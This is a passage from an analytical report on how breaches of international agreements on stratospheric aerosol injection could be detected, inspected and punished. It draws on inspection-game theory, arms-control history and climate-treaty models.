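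Once the aerosol layer has spread, the smallest release that can be detected depends on which years count as normal. The referee of the solid-particle study also objected that it measured natural variation in a quiet period, although eruptions and increasingly frequent fire smoke have disturbed the stratosphere for two decades. The objection also applies to the 2025 study by Lange and colleagues, which used the quiet years 2002–2004. Including the disturbed years would widen the normal range, so a release would have to be larger to be detected.

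Even in quiet years, a limit of two standard deviations is too low for a treaty alarm. If errors are normally distributed and independent from month to month, states that checked once a month would have a 24% chance of at least one false alarm a year. At three standard deviations, this falls to 1.6%.

Reflective, a non-profit that supports research on sunlight reflection, lists a more basic task in its research roadmap, which is to simulate releases of many sizes, at many heights and places, and work out which features distinguish them from natural changes. Until modellers have done this, nobody can calculate p and q for the aerosol layer with much confidence.

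### Balloons and ageing satellites

The United States has begun building a network to fill the gap between experiments and large programmes. *The U.S. is building an early warning system to detect geoengineering* (2024), a New York Times report that NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, reproduced on its website, describes the network. A balloon carries a laser instrument the size of a lunchbox to about 27 kilometres, where it counts particles and measures their size. In late 2024, NOAA was launching one from Boulder, Colorado, every few weeks. NOAA and its partners launched them less often from Alaska, Hawaii, New Zealand, Réunion and Antarctica, and had just added Suriname.

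An unusual reading would lead to closer measurements from aircraft. NOAA has an instrument that can measure sulphur dioxide at one part per trillion, and its scientists think they could fly it on a NASA research plane within three weeks. The flights would cost between $1 million and $1.5 million. Aircraft measurements can also correct satellite estimates. An earlier campaign found that satellite-based estimates of sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere were far too high (NOAA, 2017).

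Sandia National Laboratories, which also works on detecting nuclear tests, has written software that uses an observed plume to estimate how much material was released, and perhaps where and when. Its developers built and tested the software with data from the Pinatubo eruption. That eruption released 15 million tonnes or more in a single burst, which is much easier to analyse than daily releases of a few hundred tonnes from moving aircraft.

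At the time, NOAA wanted three to five years of regular launches from seven sites before relying on the network to detect an unusual increase. On that schedule, the baseline would be ready in the late 2020s at the earliest, and a release that began before then could be included in the baseline.

The programme cost less than $1 million a year in 2024, but its future depends on NOAA's budget. The Trump administration has proposed cutting the agency's funding, according to La (2026), in *Michigan researchers, boaters count on NOAA data. Trump wants to cut $1.3B*. It also asked Congress to eliminate NOAA's research office, which includes the Boulder laboratory. The Senate's draft bill for 2027 rejects that request and keeps funding for the main science agencies flat or slightly higher, according to Gerard (2026), in *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents*. The bill would give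 NOAA $6.2 billion in all. This makes the balloon programme more likely to survive but does not guarantee it, since NOAA could drop a programme this small without visibly changing its total budget.

The outlook for satellites is worse. Sellitto and colleagues expect several missions that observe the stratosphere to end within a few years, and repeat other scientists' warning of a "data desert". According to Reflective, a new satellite system takes more than five years to launch after its first large funding. In *White House Satellite Cuts Could Endanger Weather Data*, Zhang (2026) reported in October that former NOAA officials also expect cuts to the agency's own satellites to make data loss more likely. States that sign an agreement in the early 2030s might therefore have a lower p than if they signed today, at least for the aerosol layer.

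### Particles that carry a signature

Yahav and colleagues propose to solve the problem of attribution by having members of a joint programme replace sulphur dioxide with labelled solid particles. Each batch would contain a declared combination of harmless trace elements or isotopes. A second, secret signature would show which factory had made it, so that nobody could simply copy another member's label. Aircraft or balloons would collect particles, and accredited laboratories would read their labels.

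The coding itself is straightforward. If N batches receive random labels of b bits each, the chance that any two share a label is about

N(N − 1)/2ᵇ⁺¹.

Twenty trace elements at ten levels each can encode about 66 bits. With ten million batches, the chance that any two have the same combination is roughly one in two million.

Labels could reveal a breach that measurements of the total miss. In the joint programme of five members, the one that released 1.2 million tonnes would account for 23.1% of the particles instead of 20%. If the layer were well mixed and all particles lasted equally long, a laboratory would have to identify about 700 particles for the difference to reach two standard errors. The same count would also expose a member that released too little. If all five members raised their releases by 20%, their shares would not change, but satellites could measure the 20% rise in the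 total.

Reading the labels may be the hardest part. The particles are about half a micrometre across and weigh less than a trillionth of a gram, and because batches mix in the layer, a laboratory would have to analyse the particles one at a time. Identifying five members takes far fewer markers than identifying ten million batches, so a simpler scheme might be enough for attribution. Yahav and colleagues present labelling as an idea to test in small trials, including whether the labels survive in the stratosphere and identify the right state.

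The proposal is much less useful against states outside the programme. Yahav and colleagues suggest treating any material without a declared label as suspect, but volcanoes produce unlabelled sulphate all the time, so an outsider that used sulphur dioxide would be adding to an existing layer. Yahav and colleagues accept that when a covert release is small, unlabelled particles would narrow the list of suspects without identifying the actor. Under a restraint agreement that bans SAI altogether, there would be no labelled particles to compare with, so the scheme would add little.

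Three of the four authors work for Stardust, and the fourth, the Columbia law professor Matthew Waxman, consults for the company. A treaty that required labelled particles would create a market for Stardust's product, which is a reason for caution about the claims made for labelling. Independent laboratories could check those claims, and states would have good reason to wait for the results before building an agreement around labelling.

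### Rough values for p, q and k

None of these studies estimates p, q or k. The values in the next table are rough judgements based on the studies. They assume a period of one year and the instruments and methods available in 2026, and they cover only physical evidence, not informants or inspections. The lag k is the average wait for an alarm, about 1/p, and q is the chance that, when nobody has cheated, an alarm occurs and survives a follow-up investigation.

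| Activity | Sulphur dioxide per year | Cooling | p | q | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Up to 100 tonnes | None | Below 0.05 | 0.01–0.05 | Over 20 years, or never |
| Pilot programme | 10,000 tonnes | 0.001°C | 0.1–0.5 | 0.01–0.05 | 2–10 years |
| Small deployment | 100,000 tonnes | 0.01°C | 0.5–0.9 | 0.01–0.05 | 1–2 years |
| Large deployment | 1 million tonnes or more | 0.1°C or more | Above 0.95 | Below 0.01 | Within the first year |
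| Excess in a joint programme | 200,000 tonnes above quota | 0.02°C | 0.05–0.2 | 0.05–0.1 | 5–20 years |

The first and fourth rows are the best supported because they follow the conclusions of Smith and colleagues. The second and third fill the gap between them and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. For a large deployment, q is low because observers would have to misread the aircraft, the plumes and the aerosol layer all at once. In a joint programme, where aircraft and plumes are expected, states have to rely on small differences in the total.

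For a state with no existing aerosol programme, the probability of detection, p, rises steeply with the size of the breach, so a state that cheats does best to keep its breach small. But a breach small enough to have a good chance of staying hidden would cool the planet by about a thousandth of a degree, too little to matter much to a government that wanted cooler summers.

With b = 2 and L = 3, the threshold formula from the section on false alarms gives a minimum discount factor for compliance of 0.42 for a large deployment with p = 0.95 and q = 0.01, only slightly above the 0.40 needed under perfect monitoring. For an excess in a joint programme with p = 0.2 and q = 0.05, the minimum is 0.85. If p and q are both 0.1, no discount factor is high enough. States in a joint programme would learn more from weighing the material loaded onto each aircraft than from measuring the mixed layer with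 any instrument.

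## Inspection: lessons from arms-control theory

Weighing the material loaded onto each aircraft would require inspectors, or at least sealed instruments, at the airbases. The detection probability p would then depend on how often inspectors came and how much the host state let them see. Arms-control theorists have studied both choices since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned the first serious work on the subject, according to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004).

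### A game between an inspector and a state

Suppose an inspector chooses whether to visit a base while the state that runs it chooses whether to violate the agreement, and neither knows the other's choice. A violation raises the state's payoff by b if the inspector doesn't find it and lowers it by F if the inspector does. A visit lowers the inspector's payoff by c. A visit finds a violation with probability β, and finding it spares the inspector harm of D. There are no false alarms. The table gives the inspector's payoff first.

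| | State complies | State violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | −c, 0 | −c − (1 − β)D, (1 − β)b − βF |
| Inspector stays away | 0, 0 | −D, b |

If frequent visits would deter the state and a visit is worth its cost when a violation is certain, neither the inspector nor the state can settle on a fixed choice. If the inspector always visited, the state would comply and the visits would waste money. If the visits then stopped, the state would violate the agreement and visits would be worth their cost again. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

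If the inspector visits with probability i, the state is indifferent when b(1 − iβ) = iβF, which gives

i = b/[β(b + F)].

If the state violates with probability v, a visit averts expected harm of vβD and costs c, so the inspector is indifferent when

v = c/(βD).

The next table uses b = 2, c = 1 and D = 20.

| Chance that a visit finds a violation, β | Penalty F | Visits | Violations | Inspector's average loss |
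|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 40% | 10% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 20% | 10% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 8 | 20% | 5% | 1.0 |
| 0.15 | 8 | 100% | 100% | 18.0 |
| 0.15 | 18 | 67% | 33% | 6.7 |

The first two rows show that a larger penalty reduces visits but leaves the rate of violation unchanged. When F rises to 18, violating is at first no longer worthwhile, so the inspector saves money by visiting less often, until violating is as attractive as before. The state violates 10% of the time because that is the rate at which a visit's expected benefit equals its cost, and this rate does not depend on F. With fewer visits, successful violations occur slightly more often, 9% of the time instead of 8%.

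The result would be different if the inspector kept the fines. Avenhaus applies a similar game to ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where a higher fine makes checks more profitable and so does reduce fare-dodging. The actual rate of checks was close to the model's prediction, the fare divided by the fine. But the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors, whereas in the model they cover all of it. Avenhaus suggests this was because habitual fare-dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors. A treaty inspectorate funded by fines would have a reason to accuse compliant states.

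Better detection reduces violations, as the third row shows, and it also reduces visits. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, lists among several paradoxes of information that states use the technology for checking compliance less often as it improves.

The inspector cannot visit more than 100% of the time, so visits can deter only if β is at least b/(b + F). With F = 8, that is 0.2. At β = 0.15, a state that violates under constant inspection still expects to gain 0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 8 = 0.5, so it always violates. A larger penalty does help here, because F = 18 lowers the minimum to 0.1. (With F = 25, the equivalent of permanent punishment in the repeated game at δ = 0.9, the minimum is the same 0.074 as before.)

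### Announcing the rate of inspection

Suppose the inspector in the first row announces that it will visit slightly more than 40% of the time, and the state believes it. The state now expects to lose by violating, so it complies. The inspector's average loss falls from 2 to about 0.4, the cost of the visits. A larger penalty also becomes useful, since with F = 18 the inspector can deter every violation with half as many visits.

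Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, explains why only the inspector can use this advantage. The inspector can announce a random inspection plan, but a state that has promised to comply cannot openly threaten to cheat.

The announcement has to be believable, because an inspector who expects compliance would want to save money by cancelling the visits. A treaty could require the visits and choose their dates by a lottery that all parties can check. States would have more trouble choosing the rate, because it depends on what the violator stands to gain. If b is really 3, deterrence requires visits 55% of the time, and a state facing the announced 40% would violate every time. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) studies this kind of uncertainty about the other side's payoffs. A cautious inspectorate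 would visit more often than its best estimate of b required.

Commitment matters even more when inspections can produce false alarms. Avenhaus considers false alarms that harm both sides. If the state were certain to comply, inspection could only do harm, so the inspector would stop, and full compliance is therefore not an equilibrium. Avenhaus restores full compliance by having the inspector always inspect and announce the test's sensitivity in advance. The inspector does best with the lowest false-alarm rate at which the state still complies.

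*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, treats the general problem of inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. In an ordinary test, the effect being tested for does not depend on the test, but a violator chooses how and when to breach an agreement with the test in mind.

### Rationing visits

Treaties often limit the number of inspections. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, analysed an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons on an assembly line or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, describes and extends a version in which the inspected state can count the visits and knows when none are left.

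The smallest example has two years and one visit. The state plans a single violation, gaining 1 if it succeeds and losing 1 if the inspector finds it. A visit always finds a violation committed in the same year. The inspector should visit in the first year with a probability of one third rather than one half, because a first-year visit leaves the second year unguarded. The state then gains an average of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 from a first-year violation, and the same from waiting.

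With n periods and m visits left, the general rule for these payoffs is to visit in the next period with probability

s(n − 1, m − 1)/s(n, m), where s(n, m) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)

and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. An inspector with five visits for ten periods should start at 40%, not 50%, so as to keep some in reserve.

Von Stengel allows for several violations of different value and proves that the inspector can commit to the same inspection probabilities it would use without announcing them. The state then complies while visits remain and violates once they run out. In the two-year example, the state violates a third of the time. If a detected violation harms the inspector half as much as an undetected one, announcing the plan halves the inspector's expected loss, from 0.67 to 0.33.

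The model fits thefts of nuclear material, von Stengel's own example, better than it fits SAI. A few thefts might be enough for a bomb, but extra cooling requires flights all year. If a member of a joint programme exceeded its quota only in the last two months of each year, after the visits had run out, it would release a sixth as much extra material as a member that did so all year. An inspectorate could remove this opportunity by drawing lots separately for each month, although it would then not know its yearly costs in advance.

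An inspectorate also has to divide its effort among states. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, a study prompted by the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) work, finds that the best division depends on how detection improves with effort. Suppose the chance of finding a violation is the square of the share of effort a state receives. Splitting the effort equally between two states gives a 25% chance in each, while putting it all into one state chosen at random gives an average of 50%. If the chance is instead the square root of the share, an equal split gives 71% in each, and putting it all into one state still gives an average of 50%. At an SAI base, the first few visits or instruments would probably reveal the most, which favours spreading the effort.

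### When inspectors see too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often object to inspection because inspectors would also see things that help an enemy. This is a better reason to object than the risk of being caught cheating, the only one considered so far. Coe and Vaynman use it to explain why rivals rarely agree on the outcome of an arms race without building the weapons, even though doing so would save them the cost. Fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain this, since a state could prove its compliance by opening its territory to inspectors.

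In their model, state A monitors state B, which could secretly arm. A offers B better terms in their disputes as long as B does not. Any agreement has to meet a transparency requirement, meaning that B's cheating is likely enough to come to light. Let h be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period and m its cost. Let V be how much better off B is when newly armed than when punished, and S the total value of the agreement compared with punishment. A can make compliance worthwhile for B if

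δ[h + p(1 − h)]S ≥ δhV − m.

The left side is the most that B can expect to lose by cheating, either because A detects the effort or because it succeeds and becomes obvious. The right side is the temptation to cheat. Suppose δ = 0.9, S = 1, V = 3 and m = 0.1. If the weapon has a 30% chance of completion in each period (h = 0.3), p must be at least 0.70. If the weapon is slower to build, with h = 0.1, a p of 0.10 is enough.

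For security, monitoring must also not reveal so much that A would rather attack B, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. Suppose inspections reveal that much once they are thorough enough to give p = 0.60. Then no level of inspection works for the faster weapon, while any level that gives a p between 0.10 and 0.60 works for the slower one. Without the security problem, B could always allow enough inspection to make an agreement possible, however strong its temptation to cheat.

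Coe and Vaynman support the argument with three sets of cases. By 1996, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed UN inspectors, and almost all the visits it obstructed were to Saddam Hussein's palaces or to the office that both hid weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

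Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship, which took years, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military planes. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

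During the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded once satellites could count missile silos. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles had to cover mobile launchers, which satellites could miss. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them at home. The two sides eventually agreed on more limited inspections. At one factory, for example, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

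The cases fit the theory well, especially the contrast between warships and aircraft, where the same governments negotiated in the same period. Coe and Vaynman add that these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending the security problem caused. Their measure of the problem also relies on what officials believed, and politics could have shaped those beliefs. Soviet leaders, for example, came to accept inspections partly because they decided their generals were hiding waste and incompetence rather than military strength.

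Others see political disagreement as a more basic obstacle than monitoring. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* accepts that monitoring is a problem but argues that both sides must first be open to a deal. Trachtenberg (2025) goes further in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, arguing that arms control fails because the United States wants to preserve the existing order while China and Russia want to overturn it. Coe and Vaynman would reply that even enemies gain by avoiding the cost of an arms race if each can see what the other is doing. This assumes that the two sides can find terms that both prefer to competing, which Trachtenberg disputes.

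A recent case fits both views. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. Hostility may have removed Russia's interest in the treaty, but it also makes admitting foreign inspectors more dangerous.

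For SAI, how serious this problem is would depend on who flies the planes. Inspectors at a purpose-built civilian base would learn little of military value. If an air force used converted tankers from a base that also housed bombers, the host would have the same objection as Britain in the 1930s. A joint programme could avoid this by keeping its bases separate from military ones, or by using an equivalent of the missile sensor, such as a sealed meter on the sulphur pipe that would record how many tonnes were loaded but nothing about the aircraft.

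Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third-party monitor that reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report breaches and keep other information secret. The CIA's use of the UN teams in Iraq gives host states a reason to doubt such a monitor.

### Who pays and who watches

Coe and Vaynman treat the budget for inspections as negligible next to the cost of weapons. McEvoy and Stranlund (2009), in *Self-enforcing International Environmental Agreements with Costly Monitoring for Compliance*, study environmental agreements whose members pay for an independent monitor, and find that the cost limits when cooperation is worthwhile. More surprisingly, they report in an earlier version of their work that the agreements that do form have greater participation when enforcement is costly, and that the difference is larger when monitoring is inaccurate.

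An invented example shows how this can happen. Each of twenty countries can pay 4.5 for a contribution that brings every country 1. Five is the smallest group that gains by contributing, since each member gets 5 for 4.5. Nobody leaves a group of five, because the other four would then stop contributing. A sixth member would leave, because the other five would continue without it. If each member must also pay a monitoring fee of 1, the smallest group that gains, and the only stable one, has six members. Each member still gains 0.5, and each outsider gains 6 instead of 5. But if the fee rose above 15.5, there would be no agreement, because even a group of all twenty would lose money.

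The example is about provision, where each extra contributor helps. Adding members that could never deploy SAI to a restraint agreement achieves much less. The cost of monitoring is also unlikely to decide whether an SAI agreement forms. The American balloon network costs roughly a thousandth as much as flying a fleet that lifts a million tonnes a year, so even an inspectorate costing many times more than the network would be a small part of a joint programme's budget.

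Some treaties get much of their information from the people whom violations hurt. *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai, 2002) calls this a "fire alarm", a term from research on the US Congress, which relies on interest groups to complain about government agencies instead of monitoring them itself. Dai argues that monitoring arrangements depend on whether victims can easily detect violations and whether their own governments want to protect them. World Trade Organization rules, for example, are enforced against a violator only when another state complains. Human rights bodies rarely do more than collect reports from governments, which may be the violators themselves.

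Victims would make poor monitors of SAI, because they could not tell whether aerosols had caused a drought. People who suffered bad weather would also have reason to blame a known programme, so their complaints would raise the false-alarm probability q. Insiders such as pilots and suppliers are better placed to notice a breach, although it might not harm them. Getting their help might require rewards and legal protection.

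Governments would have a strong interest in catching a state that changed their climate. Central inspection makes sense when governments want information that victims cannot supply, as under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Dai warns against copying such inspections into environmental treaties without checking that states have similar incentives. The incentives look similar for SAI, at least among states that want less cooling than the violator.

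### How SAI differs from weapons

The table compares two military activities that Coe and Vaynman discuss with the two main kinds of SAI breach.

| | Building battleships | Making bombs from nuclear material | New SAI programme of 1 million tonnes a year | Extra 200,000 tonnes in a joint programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Hard: large ships in open yards | Easy: small work at any of many military bases | Hard: 100 to 267 aircraft and fresh plumes | Easy from a distance, hard at the base |
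| Innocent activity that looks similar | Almost none | Conventional explosives testing | Cargo and tanker flights, for a polar programme | The permitted flights |
| Warning time | Years | Short | Years of preparation | None, but the effect is small |

A ban on SAI resembles the naval treaties, because states could watch for a large programme with their own satellites and informants, so no state would need to admit inspectors. A quota within a joint programme resembles the failed limits on air forces, because the forbidden activity looks like the permitted one and only people or instruments on site can tell them apart. The quota is easier to inspect in one respect, because a meter at the base could show whether a member had kept to it.

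States must also choose whether to ban dual-use equipment or allow it and inspect how it is used. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman give an extreme example from the interwar years, when the powers could have made armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, at an absurd cost to their economies. A ban on fleets that carry heavy loads to 20 kilometres would be much cheaper, since few other activities need them. States would have to inspect the tanks and cargo of ordinary jets that might serve a polar programme, because such a ban could not cover them.

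Warning time is the factor that most favours SAI agreements. A secret weapon can change the balance of power as soon as it is finished, and its owner can then demand better terms or resist punishment. Secret aerosol injection doesn't protect a violator in this way, because a late response still hurts it. Both h and V would therefore be smaller in Coe and Vaynman's condition, so a lower p would satisfy it.

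Horton and colleagues argued, however, that the United States and China may already be strong enough to resist punishment. Inspection would then do little to restrain either, because a state that can withstand punishment has no need to hide a violation.

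## Whether detection leads to a costly response

In the threshold δ ≥ b/(b + pL), detection deters a breach only through the loss L that follows it. If L is zero, the threshold is 1 whatever the value of p, so a state that expects no response will breach even if detection is certain.

The others may also fail to respond to a breach they detect. If they respond with probability ρ, pL becomes pρL. With b = 2, L = 3 and δ = 0.9, pρ must be at least 0.074 to deter a breach. For a large deployment that the others will almost certainly notice, an 8% chance of permanent punishment is enough. For a breach with p = 0.2, the chance must be about 37%.

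### Restoring the balance or punishing

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, raised this problem in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?" In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he had argued that the risk of detection would not deter a violator who expected to gain on balance even if caught.

According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé's article distinguishes two kinds of military response. Restorative measures return the injured state to the position it would have had without the treaty. Punitive measures go further and leave the violator worse off than it would have been without the treaty. Iklé expected restoration to deter poorly, because a violator gains if nobody detects the violation and roughly breaks even if somebody detects it ("heads you lose, tails we're even").

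Ending cooperation in the two-state game is a restorative measure, and it deters defection because each state values the agreement at 3 a year. By contrast, the free driver that wants 1.5°C of cooling gains 0.325 a year when a cap of 0.2°C collapses. To deter it at δ = 0.9, a permanent sanction would have to impose a loss of at least 0.36 a year, even if detection were certain.

Iklé doubted that governments would make the sacrifices needed to punish a breach, because the world public soon forgets it and an injured country may not want to endanger other policies over something that has already happened. Roberts adds that in treaties with many parties, a breach may threaten only a few of them, and the rest have little reason to act.

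SAI affects every state, but it can benefit some and harm others. Suppose the free driver in the five-state example raises cooling from 0.2°C to 0.5°C and stops there. The states that prefer 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5°C each gain 0.075 a year, and the other two each lose 0.225. Three of the five would rather accept the breach than punish it. Gradual deployment also encourages acceptance. Parker, Horton and Keith (2018), in *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means*, point out that no single flight would have a detectable effect on the climate, so talks could drag on for months or years while the programme grew.

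### Forgiving and starting again

Even states harmed by a breach may prefer to forgive it, since permanent punishment in the two-state game gives each state 0 a year instead of 3. Game theorists call a punishment renegotiation-proof if the states that carry it out do at least as well as they would by forgiving.

One way to pass this test is to have the violator make amends. It contributes alone for a fixed number of years and gets −2 a year, while the injured state contributes nothing and gets 5. The injured state prefers this to the usual 3, so it has no reason to end the punishment early. At δ = 0.9, the violator will accept a term of up to eight years, because the later gains from cooperation outweigh its losses. If the term were nine years, it would do better to leave the agreement. An eight-year term deters a breach if p is at least 0.078, slightly above the 0.074 required under permanent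 punishment.

A violator can compensate the injured members of a provision agreement by flying their missions, which saves them money. Under a restraint agreement, the injured states don't want extra cooling, so the violator would have to compensate them in another way, such as with money or emission cuts. Under both kinds of agreement, the parties must know who committed the breach.

### Ending emission cuts

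States that have promised both to cut emissions and to refrain from SAI could respond to a breach by abandoning their cuts. That would hurt the violator, but it would also increase demand for SAI. *International Climate Agreements under The Threat of Solar Geoengineering* (McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues, 2023) models each country's preferred amount of SAI as proportional to the gap between actual emission cuts and the ideal. If the other states let that gap widen by a fifth, a free driver that wanted 1.5°C of cooling would want 1.8°C. The other states would then suffer from both the extra greenhouse gases and the extra aerosols.

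The same link gives countries a reason to cut emissions more before anyone deploys. A country gains by joining an emissions agreement because larger cuts lead the free driver to deploy less, which McEvoy and colleagues call the "anti-driver" incentive. This incentive competes with the usual temptation to leave the agreement and let others cut.

SAI leads a country outside any agreement to cut emissions more if the country's preferred amount of SAI is less than φ/(θ + φ) of the free driver's, where φ is the harm from a unit of excess cooling and θ is the benefit from a unit of wanted cooling. With Weitzman's weights (φ = 3/4 and θ = 1/4), the limit is 75%. In the five-state example, the state that wants the second-most cooling prefers 0.8°C, or 53% of the free driver's amount, so the free driver would cut less and the other four states would cut more. If all countries want the same amount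 of SAI, the largest stable agreement still has only three members, as is usual in models of this type. Larger agreements become possible when preferences differ enough.

### Threatening to deploy

The threat of SAI might also make countries comply with an emissions agreement. Millard-Ball (2011), in *The Tuvalu Syndrome*, argues that most penalties in climate treaties fail because they are too mild, nobody would want to impose them, or the violator has to consent. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus a penalty, in the next period, but it could miss that target too. SAI with harmful side effects could be a severe penalty, and the country deploying it would not need anyone's consent.

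An invented example with five countries shows how the model works. Each country chooses its emission cut qᵢ, and Q is the total. Without SAI, a country's payoff is

Q − qᵢ²/2.

A country that deploys SAI gains 30 − Q, where Q is total cuts, and each of the others suffers harm d. If several want to deploy, one of them, chosen at random, does so. No country wants SAI once total cuts reach 30, so the five countries agree to cut 6 each. Each then gets 30 − 18 = 12.

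Suppose one country leaves and reduces its cut to 0.8. If the other four then cut only as much as is in their own interest in a world with SAI, some country deploys it, and the leaver's expected payoff is 16.56 − 0.8d. This is no more than 12 if d is at least 5.7, the lower end of the range. Below 5.7, SAI does too little harm to deter a country from leaving.

The upper limit on d comes from the choice facing the other four. They could prevent SAI by cutting 7.3 each, for a payoff of 3.4, or let it happen and expect 11.8 − 0.8d. If d is above 10.5, they prefer the extra cuts. The leaver can foresee this, and its payoff is 29.7 because the others make nearly all the cuts. The threat therefore sustains the agreement only when d is between 5.7 and 10.5. Millard-Ball identified the need for enough harm. Finus and Furini, in *Global Climate Governance in the Light of Geoengineering*, added the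 upper limit and found the same pattern in a repeated game.

Millard-Ball had also assumed that members of the agreement choose their cuts before outsiders do. Finus and Furini treated the order as irrelevant, but a 2024 reply showed that it matters. Members who move first can cut less, leaving the outsider to choose between making up the difference and suffering SAI. In the example with d = 20, the four remaining members cut 5.9 each and the leaver cuts 6.5. The leaver gets 9.2, less than the 12 it gave up by leaving, and the four get 12.7. This threat works for any d of at least 16.9. It is also renegotiation-proof, because the four do better than before, whereas punishment by SAI leaves everyone worse off.

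Moving first can weaken an agreement as well as strengthen it. In the example, at d = 8, the four members would get 5.4 each if SAI went ahead, but 9.5 each if they moved first and made the leaver cut 4.4. They would therefore move first, and the leaver would get 20.4. This casts doubt on the reply's claim that members who move first can still use the threat to deploy when d is lower.

All these results assume that countries are identical and either deploy SAI or don't. They also assume that countries agree on d, although the harm from SAI is one of the most disputed quantities in the subject.

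### Trade measures and payments

Trade restrictions can be punitive in Iklé's sense because they take away something unrelated to aerosols. They also cost the states that impose them. Millard-Ball thinks that the threat of trade restrictions may be credible in simpler cases, such as ozone-depleting chemicals, but that fear of a trade war could keep it from being credible for climate.

Suppose the two states that each lose 0.225 a year from a breach impose sanctions, and each loses another 0.1 a year while the sanctions last. After five years, either the violator gives in or the two states lift the sanctions. At δ = 0.9, imposing sanctions is worthwhile for them only if the chance that the violator gives in is above 31%. The two states might also accept a compromise. If the violator expects to settle at 0.35°C of cooling, it expects to gain from the breach, because it had promised to accept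 only 0.2°C.

The other states could instead pay potential violators to comply and stop paying after a breach. In the five-state example, the three states that want more than 0.2°C of cooling would gain 0.075, 0.15 and 0.325 a year by cooling the planet alone to their preferred levels, so the payments must total at least 0.55 a year. The two states that want 0.2°C or less gain 1.95 a year from having the cap rather than the 1.5°C they would otherwise face, so they can afford the payments.

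Economists have proved that such a bargaining range exists more generally in a model where a country's losses rise with the square of the difference between the actual amount of SAI and the amount it prefers. They also find that deeper emission cuts reduce the payments needed, because countries then want less SAI.

A threat to withhold a payment is more credible than a threat to impose a sanction, because withholding saves the punishing countries money. The difficulty is getting countries to start paying. Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2019), in *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering*, leave such payments out of their model because treaties that require payments to other countries often meet strong domestic opposition.

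### Counter-geoengineering

Injured states might also undo the cooling themselves. Parker and colleagues describe two methods of counter-geoengineering, neither of which exists yet. A state could release a warming agent, such as a short-lived greenhouse gas, or neutralise the aerosols, perhaps with a substance that made them clump together and fall out of the stratosphere.

Parker and colleagues think the threat would be credible only if the method cost little compared with the damage from SAI, had acceptable side effects and did not last much longer than the aerosols. Sulphur hexafluoride, a very strong greenhouse gas, fails the third condition because it stays in the atmosphere for more than 3,000 years. Difluoromethane lasts about five years and is a better candidate.

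*Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) argues more confidently that states could do this soon, using methane. It argues that even a 25% fall in natural gas production might not deter a state. But methane lasts about a decade, several times as long as sulphate droplets, so a state that used it would still be warming the planet years after the SAI had stopped.

Parker and colleagues describe a two-step game in which state A decides whether to deploy SAI and state B then decides whether to counter it. If B would rather counter SAI than accept the cooling, and A would rather have no SAI than SAI that B cancels, A never deploys, so B effectively has a veto. This depends on A knowing B's preferences. If A doesn't know them, both states may keep increasing their efforts in the hope that the other will back down.

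Heyen and colleagues let two countries choose at the same time. In an invented example of their model, each country loses more the further the temperature is from the one it prefers, and it also pays for its own intervention:

loss = (T − Tᵢ)² + gᵢ²/2,

where T is the total temperature change, Tᵢ the change that country i prefers and gᵢ the change it causes. Suppose A wants 0.9°C of cooling and B wants 0.1°C of warming. The table gives their losses, multiplied by 100.

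| Outcome | Temperature change | A's loss | B's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cools alone | −0.60°C | 27 | 49 | 76 |
| A cools and B warms | −0.32°C | 101 | 53 | 154 |
| Neither intervenes | 0 | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| Joint deployment | −0.36°C | 31 | 22 | 54 |

If nobody can counter SAI, A cools alone and refuses joint deployment because it would raise A's loss from 27 to 31. Once B can warm the planet, A cannot count on a loss of 27. When A has cooled by 0.6°C, B's best reply is 0.47°C of warming, which immediately reduces B's loss from 49 to 16. B would therefore want to carry out its threat. If A then responds, they reach the outcome in the second row, which Heyen and colleagues call a "climate clash".

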